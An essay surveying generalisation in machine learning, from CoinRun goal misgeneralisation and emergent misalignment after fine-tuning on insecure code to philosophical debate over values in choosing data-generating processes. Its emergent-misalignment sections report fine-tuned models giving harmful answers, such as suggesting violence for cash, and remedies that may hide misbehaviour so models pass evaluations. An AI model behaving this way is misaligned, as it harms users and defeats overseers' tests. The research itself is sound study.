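*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes CoinRun, a video game designed to measure generalisation. The player, a program called an *agent*, starts at the far left of each level and has to pass obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward, which only the coin gives. The game can generate unlimited new levels, so an ordinary held-out test is easy to run. But "go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every level, including the test levels.

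Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that always moved or jumped to the right, so the agent got most of its coins by running into them while moving right. On some levels it jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind the agent.

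The rules "go right" and "go to the wall at the end" also produce the same moves on these levels. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the two rules by making the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it in all 114 trials. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest value just before the wall. The part that chose the moves had therefore learned a different rule from the part that estimated reward, and neither had learned "go to the coin".

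When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents pursued the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, found that training with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, and it kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. Nobody can tell in advance how much variety in training a given pair of rules requires.

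### Language models with equal test loss

In *Position*, a 2024 paper on language models, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues argue that low test loss cannot explain the abilities people care about most, because models with the same test loss can differ in those abilities. They trained small transformers on strings such as "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb", which follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. They then gave the models openings that broke the second rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether the completed strings still followed the first.

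No string in the training distribution starts like this, so the loss does not depend on how a model continues such an opening. To show how much these continuations can vary, the researchers trained some models with extra examples of such openings, completed with either equal or unequal numbers.

| Training | Loss on held-out strings | Completions with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
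| Extra examples with unequal numbers | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Extra examples with equal numbers | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses are close but not identical, and the two extremes needed extra data, so the ordinary runs are better evidence about normal training. Across 20 seeds, they ranged from 34% to 63%, a wide spread for an ability that the loss does not measure.

Large language models train on such varied text that few prompts are strictly impossible, but many are extremely rare. Suppose that one text in a million contains a certain kind of prompt, and that the right next word has probability 0.6 and a wrong one 0.3. A model that swaps the two gives the wrong answer to every such prompt. Its average loss per text rises by only

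$$10^{-6} \times (0.6 - 0.3)\ln 2 \approx 2 \times 10^{-7},$$

far too little for an ordinary test to detect. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for in-context learning. For a certain family of artificial languages, they construct a model whose loss is as close as one likes to the optimum but which gives the wrong answer after a long series of worked examples. Like the reversed labelling, this model is built to make a point, and nothing suggests that training would produce it. They conclude that real language models learn in context because of their inductive biases, which the test loss alone does not reveal.

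Two networks that give the same output for every input may still give different outputs after further training if their weights differ. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which models with equal loss before further training differed by 10% in accuracy on a new task afterwards.

### Narrow data and broad changes

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on answers that contained insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. In some cases it suggested violence as a way to make quick cash. The training data fit both "write insecure code" and "give harmful answers", and a held-out test of more coding requests would score the two rules equally.

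Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, describe three competing explanations. The first is that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona already latent in the model, the second is that the model picks up the intent implied by the data, and the third is that the cause lies in the training process itself. Each rests on different models and datasets, so there is not yet enough evidence to choose between them.

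The learned rule seems to lie somewhere between the narrow one and the broad one. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far 822 ordinary prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

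Li and colleagues also rewrote datasets from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing the content. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. They take both results as evidence against the persona explanation, since models that were only told to play a harmful character showed no such link with distance. That comparison counts against a complete switch of character, but a persona that some prompts evoke more strongly than others could produce the same pattern. The correlation of −0.73 may also overstate the support for the theory, because the researchers report it for the network layer where it was strongest.

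The usual measure of emergent misalignment also has problems. Many studies ask the model eight open questions, have another language model grade the answers from 0 to 100, and count coherent answers as misaligned if their alignment grade is below 30. *Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, applied this measure to models fine-tuned on harmless material. Models trained on aesthetic preferences gave 5.88% misaligned answers, and those trained on scatological preferences gave 4.52%. An earlier study had found 4.01% after training on deliberately insecure code. Either harmless data can also cause broad misalignment, or a rate of about 5% is weak evidence of it.

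Domingues and colleagues designed a broader test, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, from deception to discrimination. They applied it to eight models and 13 datasets, leaving out items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. For 12 of the datasets they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. These showed almost no misalignment, so the prompts alone cannot explain the effect. Some models with nearly the same score on the eight questions behaved very differently on the longer test, so this score has the same weakness as held-out accuracy. However, the researchers fine-tuned each combination of model and dataset with only one seed, although D'Amour and colleagues had shown that seeds can matter.

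In a less alarming example from *Weird Generalization*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to name bird species using archaic names. The training answers fit both "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone in the nineteenth century would". According to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), GPT-4.1 adopted a broad nineteenth-century persona, an open-weight model showed a much weaker effect, and the small model Qwen3-8B showed no significant one. So the same answers can lead different models to different rules, presumably because of what each model had learned before. As a control in its own experiments, *Homeopathic Learning* uses the same questions with the birds' modern names, so that only the age of the names changes.

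### An instruction that changes the explanation

Betley and colleagues' controls suggest a way to influence which rule a model learns. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when the data presented it as educational. Secure code did not cause it either. Both versions of the insecure-code data fit the rule "give harmful answers", but the educational version also fits "give users what they ask for".

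*Inoculation prompting* deliberately uses this. During fine-tuning, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "write insecure code", but leave the answers in the training data unchanged. They remove the instruction when the model goes into use.

A small calculation shows why this could work. Suppose a harmful assistant writes insecure code 90% of the time, whatever the request, while an obedient assistant does so 90% of the time when asked for insecure code and 5% of the time otherwise. Each insecure answer to an ordinary request then multiplies the odds that the assistant is harmful by 18. When the request is for insecure code, an insecure answer is equally likely from either assistant, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Gradient descent does not calculate these odds, so the example is only an analogy.

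The educational control supports the idea, but it does not establish how well inoculation works for other kinds of behaviour. The unwanted behaviour may also remain and appear whenever a prompt resembles the training instruction, and a test without that instruction cannot rule this out. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that some remedies for emergent misalignment hide it in this way, so that models pass standard evaluations but misbehave in particular contexts.

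### Evidence that separates the rivals

One well-chosen case can distinguish two rules that 10,000 more cases from the same collection would not. A level with the coin in the middle separates "go to the coin" from "go right" because the two rules require different moves there. But someone has to think of the rival rule first. Langosco and colleagues would have had no reason to build a permeable wall if nobody had suspected that the agent might be heading for the wall.

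It helps to ask how new cases differ from the old ones. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post, gives the example of a network that learns to recognise forks. If the training set has forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is new but falls between familiar examples. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below is much further from them. Calling both "out of distribution" hides this difference. The post recommends adding unusual cases like the wooden fork to the training data, but acknowledges that nobody knows how much this would help language models with high-stakes decisions.

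An intervention changes one feature of a case and leaves the rest alone. For example, erasing the ink from a photograph of a lesion would show directly whether a diagnosis depends on the ink. D'Amour and colleagues did something similar with 100 versions of BERT, an older language model, that they had trained to judge how similar two sentences are. They had each model compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", then repeated this for other professions. All the models had accuracy scores between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between their gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some relied on stereotypes far more than others.

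Records of how people collected the data can reveal a rival rule before anyone tests for it. A note that doctors drew the ink after examining the patient shows that the marks will be missing from new cases. A record of which camera took each photograph lets researchers hold out all the photographs from one type of camera instead of a random sample. For the epidemic, measurements of how long patients stay infectious would fix $D$, and the early growth rate would then determine $\beta$.

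In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) checked their own data and found that it fitted a second rule. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice until it became broadly misaligned, then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and further training on risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers, written by GPT-4o, were much longer than the risky ones, so the data fitted "write long answers" as well as "give safe advice". When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid reversal disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

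A test can also distinguish between two explanations of a model's behaviour without showing which behaviour its designers should have wanted. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem about 89% of the time, which establishes that it had learned to follow colour more than shape. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the designers meant the yellow line to represent.

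## Is the choice of data-generating process a value judgement?

Arguments about whether a model has memorised or generalised often treat two questions as one. The first is which process produced the training data. This is a factual question, and further evidence can help answer it even when the training data cannot. The second is which process should generate the cases we use to judge the model, and the answer depends on what people want the model for.

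The skin-cancer network that relied on ink marks raises both questions. Whether doctors drew the ink before anyone took the photographs is a fact about the clinics that supplied the images. A clinic that buys the network decides whether to run it before or after a doctor has seen the patient. After that decision, the share of its photographs that will contain ink is again a matter of fact, though nobody can be certain of it in advance.

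Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* discusses a case with higher stakes, that of COMPAS, a program that gives American judges a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores from more than 7,000 uses of it with whether the defendants were rearrested within two years. Rearrest and reoffending are different processes, since police do not catch everyone and may watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. A model could therefore generalise relative to one and not the other. Finding out how far the two differ requires more than arrest records, and no records could settle which one a court should care about.

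### Two networks and an uncertain use

A small calculation separates the beliefs in such a decision from the values. Suppose a developer has two networks for diagnosing skin cancer. Network $f$ relies partly on the ink doctors use to mark lesions, and network $g$ ignores it. Under process $P$, clinics run the network after a doctor has marked the lesion. Under process $Q$, they run it first, so there is no ink. The developer gives $P$ a probability of 0.9 and $Q$ 0.1.

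| | Error rate under $P$ | Error rate under $Q$ | Expected cost if all errors cost 1 | Expected cost if errors under $Q$ cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 2% | 60% | 0.078 | 0.318 |
| $g$ | 8% | 10% | 0.082 | 0.122 |

The first expected loss is $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.078$, and we calculate the others the same way. If we weight all errors equally, $f$ has a slightly lower expected loss than $g$, 7.8% compared with 8.2%. But an error under $Q$ may well be worse, because no doctor has looked at the patient yet. If we weight errors under $Q$ five times as heavily, $g$ has a much lower expected loss.

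The two probabilities and the four error rates are beliefs, and evidence could show that any of them is wrong. How bad the errors are relative to each other is a value judgement. So is the decision to minimise average harm, since a developer who wanted to limit the worst-case harm would choose $g$ even if the errors were equally bad.

Let $q$ be the probability of $Q$ and $c$ the cost of an error under $Q$ relative to one under $P$. The developer should choose $g$ when

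$$\frac{q}{1-q}\times c > \frac{0.08 - 0.02}{0.60 - 0.10} = 0.12.$$

With $q = 0.1$, the choice changes at $c = 1.08$, so $f$ is no longer preferred if errors under $Q$ count just over 8% more. The choice also changes if all errors count equally and the probability of $Q$ is 11% instead of 10%.

Belief and value enter this condition only as a product, so they are hard to tell apart from outside. A developer who gives $Q$ a probability of 10% and counts errors under $Q$ five times will choose the same network as one who gives $Q$ a probability of 36% and counts all errors equally. Sterkenburg cites the philosopher Eric Winsberg's view that people cannot cleanly separate the two in practice, though they remain distinct as concepts. The distinction matters in practice here because the two developers would disagree about how many clinics run the network first, and a survey of clinics could show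 that one of them is mistaken.

Such a survey might be more useful than any argument about costs. A developer who knew which process applied would use $f$ under $P$ and $g$ under $Q$. With equal costs, this would reduce the expected error from 7.8% to 2.8%.

### How sure is sure enough

The calculation is a modern version of an argument that the philosopher Richard Rudner published in 1953. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in such a case *inductive risk*. In the example, a developer who treats errors under $P$ and $Q$ as equally bad can act as if $P$ were true when its probability is above 89.3%. If errors under $Q$ are five times as bad, the threshold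 rises to 97.7%.

Johnson applies the argument to a program that detects human shapes. An accuracy of 75% would be acceptable for switching on office lights, but a self-driving car that has to avoid pedestrians needs near-perfect accuracy. She concludes that a program can only be accurate enough for a particular use.

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey considered whether scientists could avoid such value judgements by only reporting how probable hypotheses are, instead of accepting or rejecting them. Our developer could similarly publish all four error rates and let each clinic supply its own probabilities and decide how bad each error would be. COMPAS might seem to work this way, since it gives a score and the judge makes the decision.

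Rudner anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that 0.9 is the right figure, and could be wrong about that too. Defenders of Jeffrey's position answer that having a degree of confidence is not an act, so there is nothing to accept. This is reasonable for an ideal reasoner whose probabilities follow automatically from the evidence, and Johnson suggests that a machine may come closer to this ideal than a scientist. But someone has to build the machine, and she cites an argument that every complex statistical analysis requires a choice between types of probability distribution. People also treat a score as more than just another piece of information. According to the studies she cites, risk scores sway judges' rulings, often in ways that widen disparities in sentencing.

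Training a network raises a further difficulty for Jeffrey's division of labour, because the loss function sets how much each kind of error counts before anyone reports anything. Suppose that two in three parcels arrive on time and the rest are ten days late. For this same process, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is a delay of 3.3 days, while the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is no delay. A network that outputs a probability for each length of delay leaves more of the decision to its users, but they can rely on it only if its probabilities are roughly right for their own parcels.

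### Whether values have to fill the gap

Inductive risk concerns what to do with a conclusion. Some philosophers hold that values enter earlier, in choosing which conclusion to draw, because data alone never single out one and something else has to settle the choice.

Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, starts from the no-free-lunch theorems. She takes them to show that, without assumptions about the problem, predictive accuracy gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another. She argues that this also removes the obvious reason for relying on simplicity or another traditional mark of a good theory, which is that such theories tend to be accurate. The choice therefore needs another basis, and she regards *non-epistemic values*, meaning practical, moral or political considerations, as the natural candidate. The argument is ambitious because it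 does not depend on human weakness or a politically sensitive subject, so if it works, it applies to research on crystals as much as to research on crime.

The weak point of this argument is its last step. Sterkenburg and Grünwald pointed out that the theorems concern algorithms that work from data alone, but researchers usually know something about a problem besides the data. Sterkenburg replies to Dotan that researchers can restrict the candidate rules to those they think likely to be accurate in the domain they are studying. They would then be choosing rules based on a belief about the domain, and their aim would still be accuracy.

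A critic can ask what justifies that belief, and then what justifies the answer, until there is no evidence left to cite. Johnson thinks that this chain has to stop somewhere and that the decision to stop is pragmatic. Sterkenburg doubts that designers need to make any such decision. He adds that values would do no better as a foundation, because if they could justify our expectations about unseen cases, they would solve Hume's problem of induction. This seems right. A company may want a model that works for new customers because it wishes to serve them, but that wish is no reason to expect the model to work.

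Johnson's own argument relies less on the theorems than on the difficulty of separating *epistemic* values, such as accuracy and simplicity, from political ones. She takes this point from the philosopher Helen Longino and interprets it in two ways.

On one reading, the choice between standards for judging theories is political. Scientists traditionally prefer new theories that agree with accepted ones. Longino contrasts this with a preference for novelty, which feminists have adopted because accepted theories helped to hide women's oppression. People content with the status quo have a political reason to prefer agreement. If both preferences rest on political reasons, neither the traditional standards nor the feminist ones are neutral.

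The other reading concerns what a standard means in practice in a particular society. In 1992 American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien at the same dose for men and women. The trials had not accounted for the fact that women's bodies process the drug differently on average. Twenty years later, research on impaired driving found that women were receiving nearly twice the dose they should, and that many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to make driving unsafe. In Johnson's view, the researchers were following the epistemic value of simplicity, but in a society that treats men as the standard case, the simple assumption was that everyone is like a man.

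The Ambien case is good evidence that social attitudes affect which assumptions look harmless, but weaker evidence that epistemic considerations can't be separated from political ones. The recommended dose was wrong for women because of how their bodies process the drug, regardless of anyone's politics, and measurements on women would have revealed the error. Sterkenburg distinguishes the reason that moves someone to make a choice from the reason that would justify it. For example, a politician who owns nursing homes may vote for better care of the elderly to make money, although there are good public reasons for the same vote. Similarly, political attitudes may explain why researchers assumed that one dose would suit both men and women, but only facts about metabolism could have justified the assumption.

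Johnson could answer that the facts often have a political history. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (Deng and Varzi, 2019) shows how a simple pattern can mislead, using the example of a company that has rejected women for twenty years and so has records in which being a woman predicts rejection. A model trained on these records might accurately predict the same managers' future decisions, and so pass a held-out test, but it could still be a poor guide to who would do the job well. Past injustice shaped the process that produced the data, but which process that was is still a question of fact. The company makes a value judgement when it decides whether to imitate its managers or to find good employees.

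The word "value" can also make the conclusion look easier to reach than it is. Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, objects to the term because people commonly understand values as ends in themselves, whereas criteria such as simplicity are means of getting closer to the truth. Whether such a criterion works as a means does not depend on the preferences of the person using it.

### Assumptions built into a network

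Sterkenburg's main example is a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They designed it around what they knew about recognising shapes. For instance, a local feature detector that is useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in others, so the network applies the same detectors across the whole image.

The assumption that neighbouring pixels are related is a claim about images, and it can be false. It was false for Kadkhodaie and colleagues' shuffled face photographs, which convolutional networks denoised less well than unshuffled photographs. A designer's preferences would not have improved the denoising.

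Other choices in the 1989 network had less to do with images. The researchers measured error by squared distance because the training method needs a smooth loss, which a count of mistakes is not. They chose the random starting weights to suit the activation function. Sterkenburg accepts that knowledge of the task did not force such choices and that they were made partly for convenience. He also concedes that learning theorists assume independent draws from one distribution partly to simplify the mathematics. He leaves open whether convenience should count as a value in the same sense as fairness.

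Choosing a data-generating process for convenience probably should not count as a value judgement, but the choice can still harm someone. LeCun and colleagues took their digits from envelopes handled by the post office in Buffalo, New York, and reported that the network sometimes failed on styles of writing missing from its training set. If a postal service elsewhere adopted such a network, people who write their sevens differently would lose more letters. Deciding that Buffalo's handwriting is representative enough involves both a belief about handwriting and a judgement about how many lost letters are acceptable.

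His reply to Dotan also suits the 1989 network better than it suits many later ones. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, argue that scientists who use machine learning build their models mostly without regard to the theory of their own field. If so, scientists do not always choose a network's assumptions because they believe them true of the domain. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, rejects the idea of theory-free learning and argues that machine learning needs conceptual or theoretical resources before it can infer anything.

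Both positions can be largely right if the assumptions are always present but nobody chose them for the field in question. Some come with the optimiser, as in the earlier example with one training case and three fits. Such an assumption is an accident, rather than a considered belief or a value judgement. The best reason for relying on it is that the model does well on the cases that matter.

### Whether there is a true process to find

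So far, this section has assumed that some process really did produce the data. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, deny that there is a true probability distribution behind most datasets. They say that even if quantum physics makes the world fundamentally random, its probabilities don't help predict who will repay a loan.

In their main example, borrowers with higher incomes generally default less often. Among millions of borrowers, only three combine a very high income with certain other favourable attributes, and two of the three happened to default. If the true distribution is simply the full record of all borrowers, the probability of default for such people is 2/3, and a bank that knew this should refuse the next one, a conclusion hardly anyone would accept. One more borrower of this type who repaid would reduce the figure to 1/2, and another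 would reduce it to 2/5. The bank wants a general pattern that will hold for later applicants, and a ratio among three people does not provide one.

The record also depends on where its boundaries are set. Höltgen and Williamson imagine predicting who in the United Kingdom will commit a crime within a year. If only a few people have a given set of attributes, the proportion of offenders among them may be quite different over ten years than over twenty, and the data don't determine which period is right.

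A related difficulty is the *reference-class problem*. The usual estimate of someone's risk of lung cancer is the proportion of similar people who develop it, but people can be similar in many ways. Suppose that 1% of people in a town develop the disease over some period, compared with 5% of its smokers and 2% of its smokers under 50. A 40-year-old smoker in the town belongs to all three groups. Also matching on diet, job and family history makes the group more like her, until she is the only person in it. The choice of which attributes to record therefore affects the prediction before training begins, and Höltgen and Williamson complain that researchers rarely discuss it.

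They propose replacing the distribution with a finite population, such as everyone who will apply to a certain bank between 2020 and 2030. Learning then means drawing some of these cases and predicting the others. They prove a guarantee for this setting without using probability. It applies to any class of rules that is not too rich. If the training set is large enough, and at least as many cases remain outside it, then for the vast majority of possible training sets of that size, every rule in the class has nearly the same error rate on the training cases as on the rest.

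A "large enough" training set can be very large. The theorem measures the richness of a class by its *VC dimension*, the greatest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 10 and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the bound is almost uninformative with 40,000 training cases. With 45,000, it limits exceptional draws to at most about one in 80,000.

The theorem counts draws, and a bank doesn't draw its training set at random from past and future applicants. It has only the past ones. Its training set is one of the possible draws, and nothing in the count shows that it is a typical one. To study this problem, Höltgen and Williamson borrow a formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng. For a population of $N$ cases and a sample of $l$, the size of the difference between the model's average error in the two is

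$$|\rho| \times \sqrt{\frac{N-l}{l}} \times \sigma,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the sample and being a case that the model gets wrong, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose that the population has a million cases, the sample has 10,000, and the model is wrong about 10% of the population, so that $\sigma = 0.3$. A correlation of only 0.01 then produces a difference of 3 percentage points. A random held-out test taken from the same 10,000 cases could not detect it.

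Using a finite population still requires an assumption about unseen cases, but the assumption is now about how the sample relates to the population, which is easier to examine. People must also specify which applicants, years and attributes they mean, and some of those choices depend on values. But once the bank has specified its population, the model's error rate over it is a fact, even if nobody will know it until 2030.

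Höltgen and Williamson expect the usual view to cause more trouble when the predictions concern individual people. They cite studies of credit, rearrest and medical diagnosis in which models with nearly the same overall performance commonly gave the same person risks that differed by 20 to 40 percentage points. Someone who believes that each person has a true risk will suppose that one of these models is closer to it. On Höltgen and Williamson's view, there may be no such risk, so a low average loss cannot justify the choices that went into a model, and its builders have to defend those choices directly. They quote a claim that an algorithm for allocating job training aims at "the highest objectivity possible" because its predictions follow people's real chances, a defence that is unavailable if their view is right.

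They still regard distributions as a useful idealisation for gambling devices and random number generators. The regression experiments with transformers are such a case, because a random number generator supplied the tasks and the researchers knew its settings. The objection is strongest for data about human behaviour, where nobody can look up the settings.

### Lens flares and useful patterns

People who agree on the population can still disagree about whether a model has learned the right thing from it. Buckner considers patterns that help a network to predict but mean nothing to humans, such as those behind adversarial examples. Many discussions treat such a pattern as either signal or noise, but Buckner adds a third category, the *artefact*, which the method of observation introduces and which may still help with prediction.

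Lens flare in a photograph is an artefact. It reliably indicates where the light came from, but it was not in the scene. In Buckner's other example, sunlight flickering through the trees on one cycling route in Germany regularly gave him the visual disturbance that comes with some migraines. It happened nowhere else during his time there, so it predicted his location perfectly, but nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

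Where a pattern comes from is a factual question, and Buckner suggests ways to investigate it. Researchers can work out which design choices in a network produce which patterns. They can train different kinds of network on the same data and see whether the pattern appears in all of them. They can also intervene on the pattern itself. If changing a pattern in a protein changed how the protein folds, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is more than an artefact, even if no human could make sense of it.

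If something is unfamiliar to us, that is only weak evidence that it isn't real. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see striking contrasts in plumage that looks dull to us. Those contrasts may be important for understanding the birds' mating displays.

Whether an artefact matters depends on the purpose. When engineers add up smooth waves to approximate a signal with a sudden jump, the result overshoots near the jump. The overshoot helps to locate the jump but gives the wrong value for the signal there. In information science, people often define an artefact as something unintended or undesired, and by that definition the lens flares that the director J. J. Abrams deliberately put into *Star Trek* are not artefacts.

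"Spurious correlation" is a similarly mixed term. Deng and Varzi describe a classifier that appeared to recognise criminals from portraits with high accuracy, until critics found that it was detecting whether people frowned. Calling this correlation spurious could mean that frowning will stop predicting the label on portraits from elsewhere, which anyone can test with new photographs. It could also mean that frowning does not cause crime, which is true but would not matter to someone who only wanted to sort the original portraits. In the hiring example, the correlation between gender and rejection might persist as long as the same managers stay. A person who still calls it spurious is objecting to the use of the pattern, and a higher test score would not answer that objection.

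### What is left for values to decide

The strong thesis, that the choice of process is wholly a matter of value, is inconsistent with these examples. It cannot explain the cases of the shuffled faces and the Ambien dose, where people's assumptions about the world were false. It also implies that the developer of the skin-cancer networks could set the probability of $Q$ at will, even though a survey of clinics might refute the figure. The thesis is more plausible if it covers only which population a model ought to serve, but someone who has chosen a population can still be badly wrong about what it contains.

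A weaker thesis is that values still have a role after people have stated their evidence and purpose. Two clinics that both want to diagnose skin cancer could agree on every probability and error rate in the table, yet choose different networks because one is more worried about missing a case that no doctor has seen. If a clinic's statement of purpose included how bad each kind of error is and its attitude to risk, it could choose by arithmetic alone, but the statement would then contain its values. Hardly anyone states a purpose in such detail, so the weaker thesis describes most real decisions.

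COMPAS is an example where values matter even if everyone knows the data-generating process exactly. Suppose 50 of the 100 defendants in group A will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in group B. Suppose also that a program flags 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and that 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 40 | 16 |
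| Flagged wrongly | 10 | 4 |
| Share of people who will not reoffend but are flagged | 20% | 5% |

The program is equally reliable for both groups in two respects, but a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to receive a flag. ProPublica made this kind of complaint about COMPAS, which it found was almost twice as likely to wrongly label black defendants as future criminals as it was white defendants. Johnson cites proofs that a program cannot in general satisfy all three standards of equality at once. More data about who reoffends would not show which standard to give up.

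But values do not affect every choice between models. Suppose the developer trains a third network on photographs with the ink erased, and it errs 2% of the time under $P$ and 10% under $Q$. It matches the better of $f$ and $g$ under each process, so anyone who gives both processes some chance would prefer it to either network, however serious they consider the errors.
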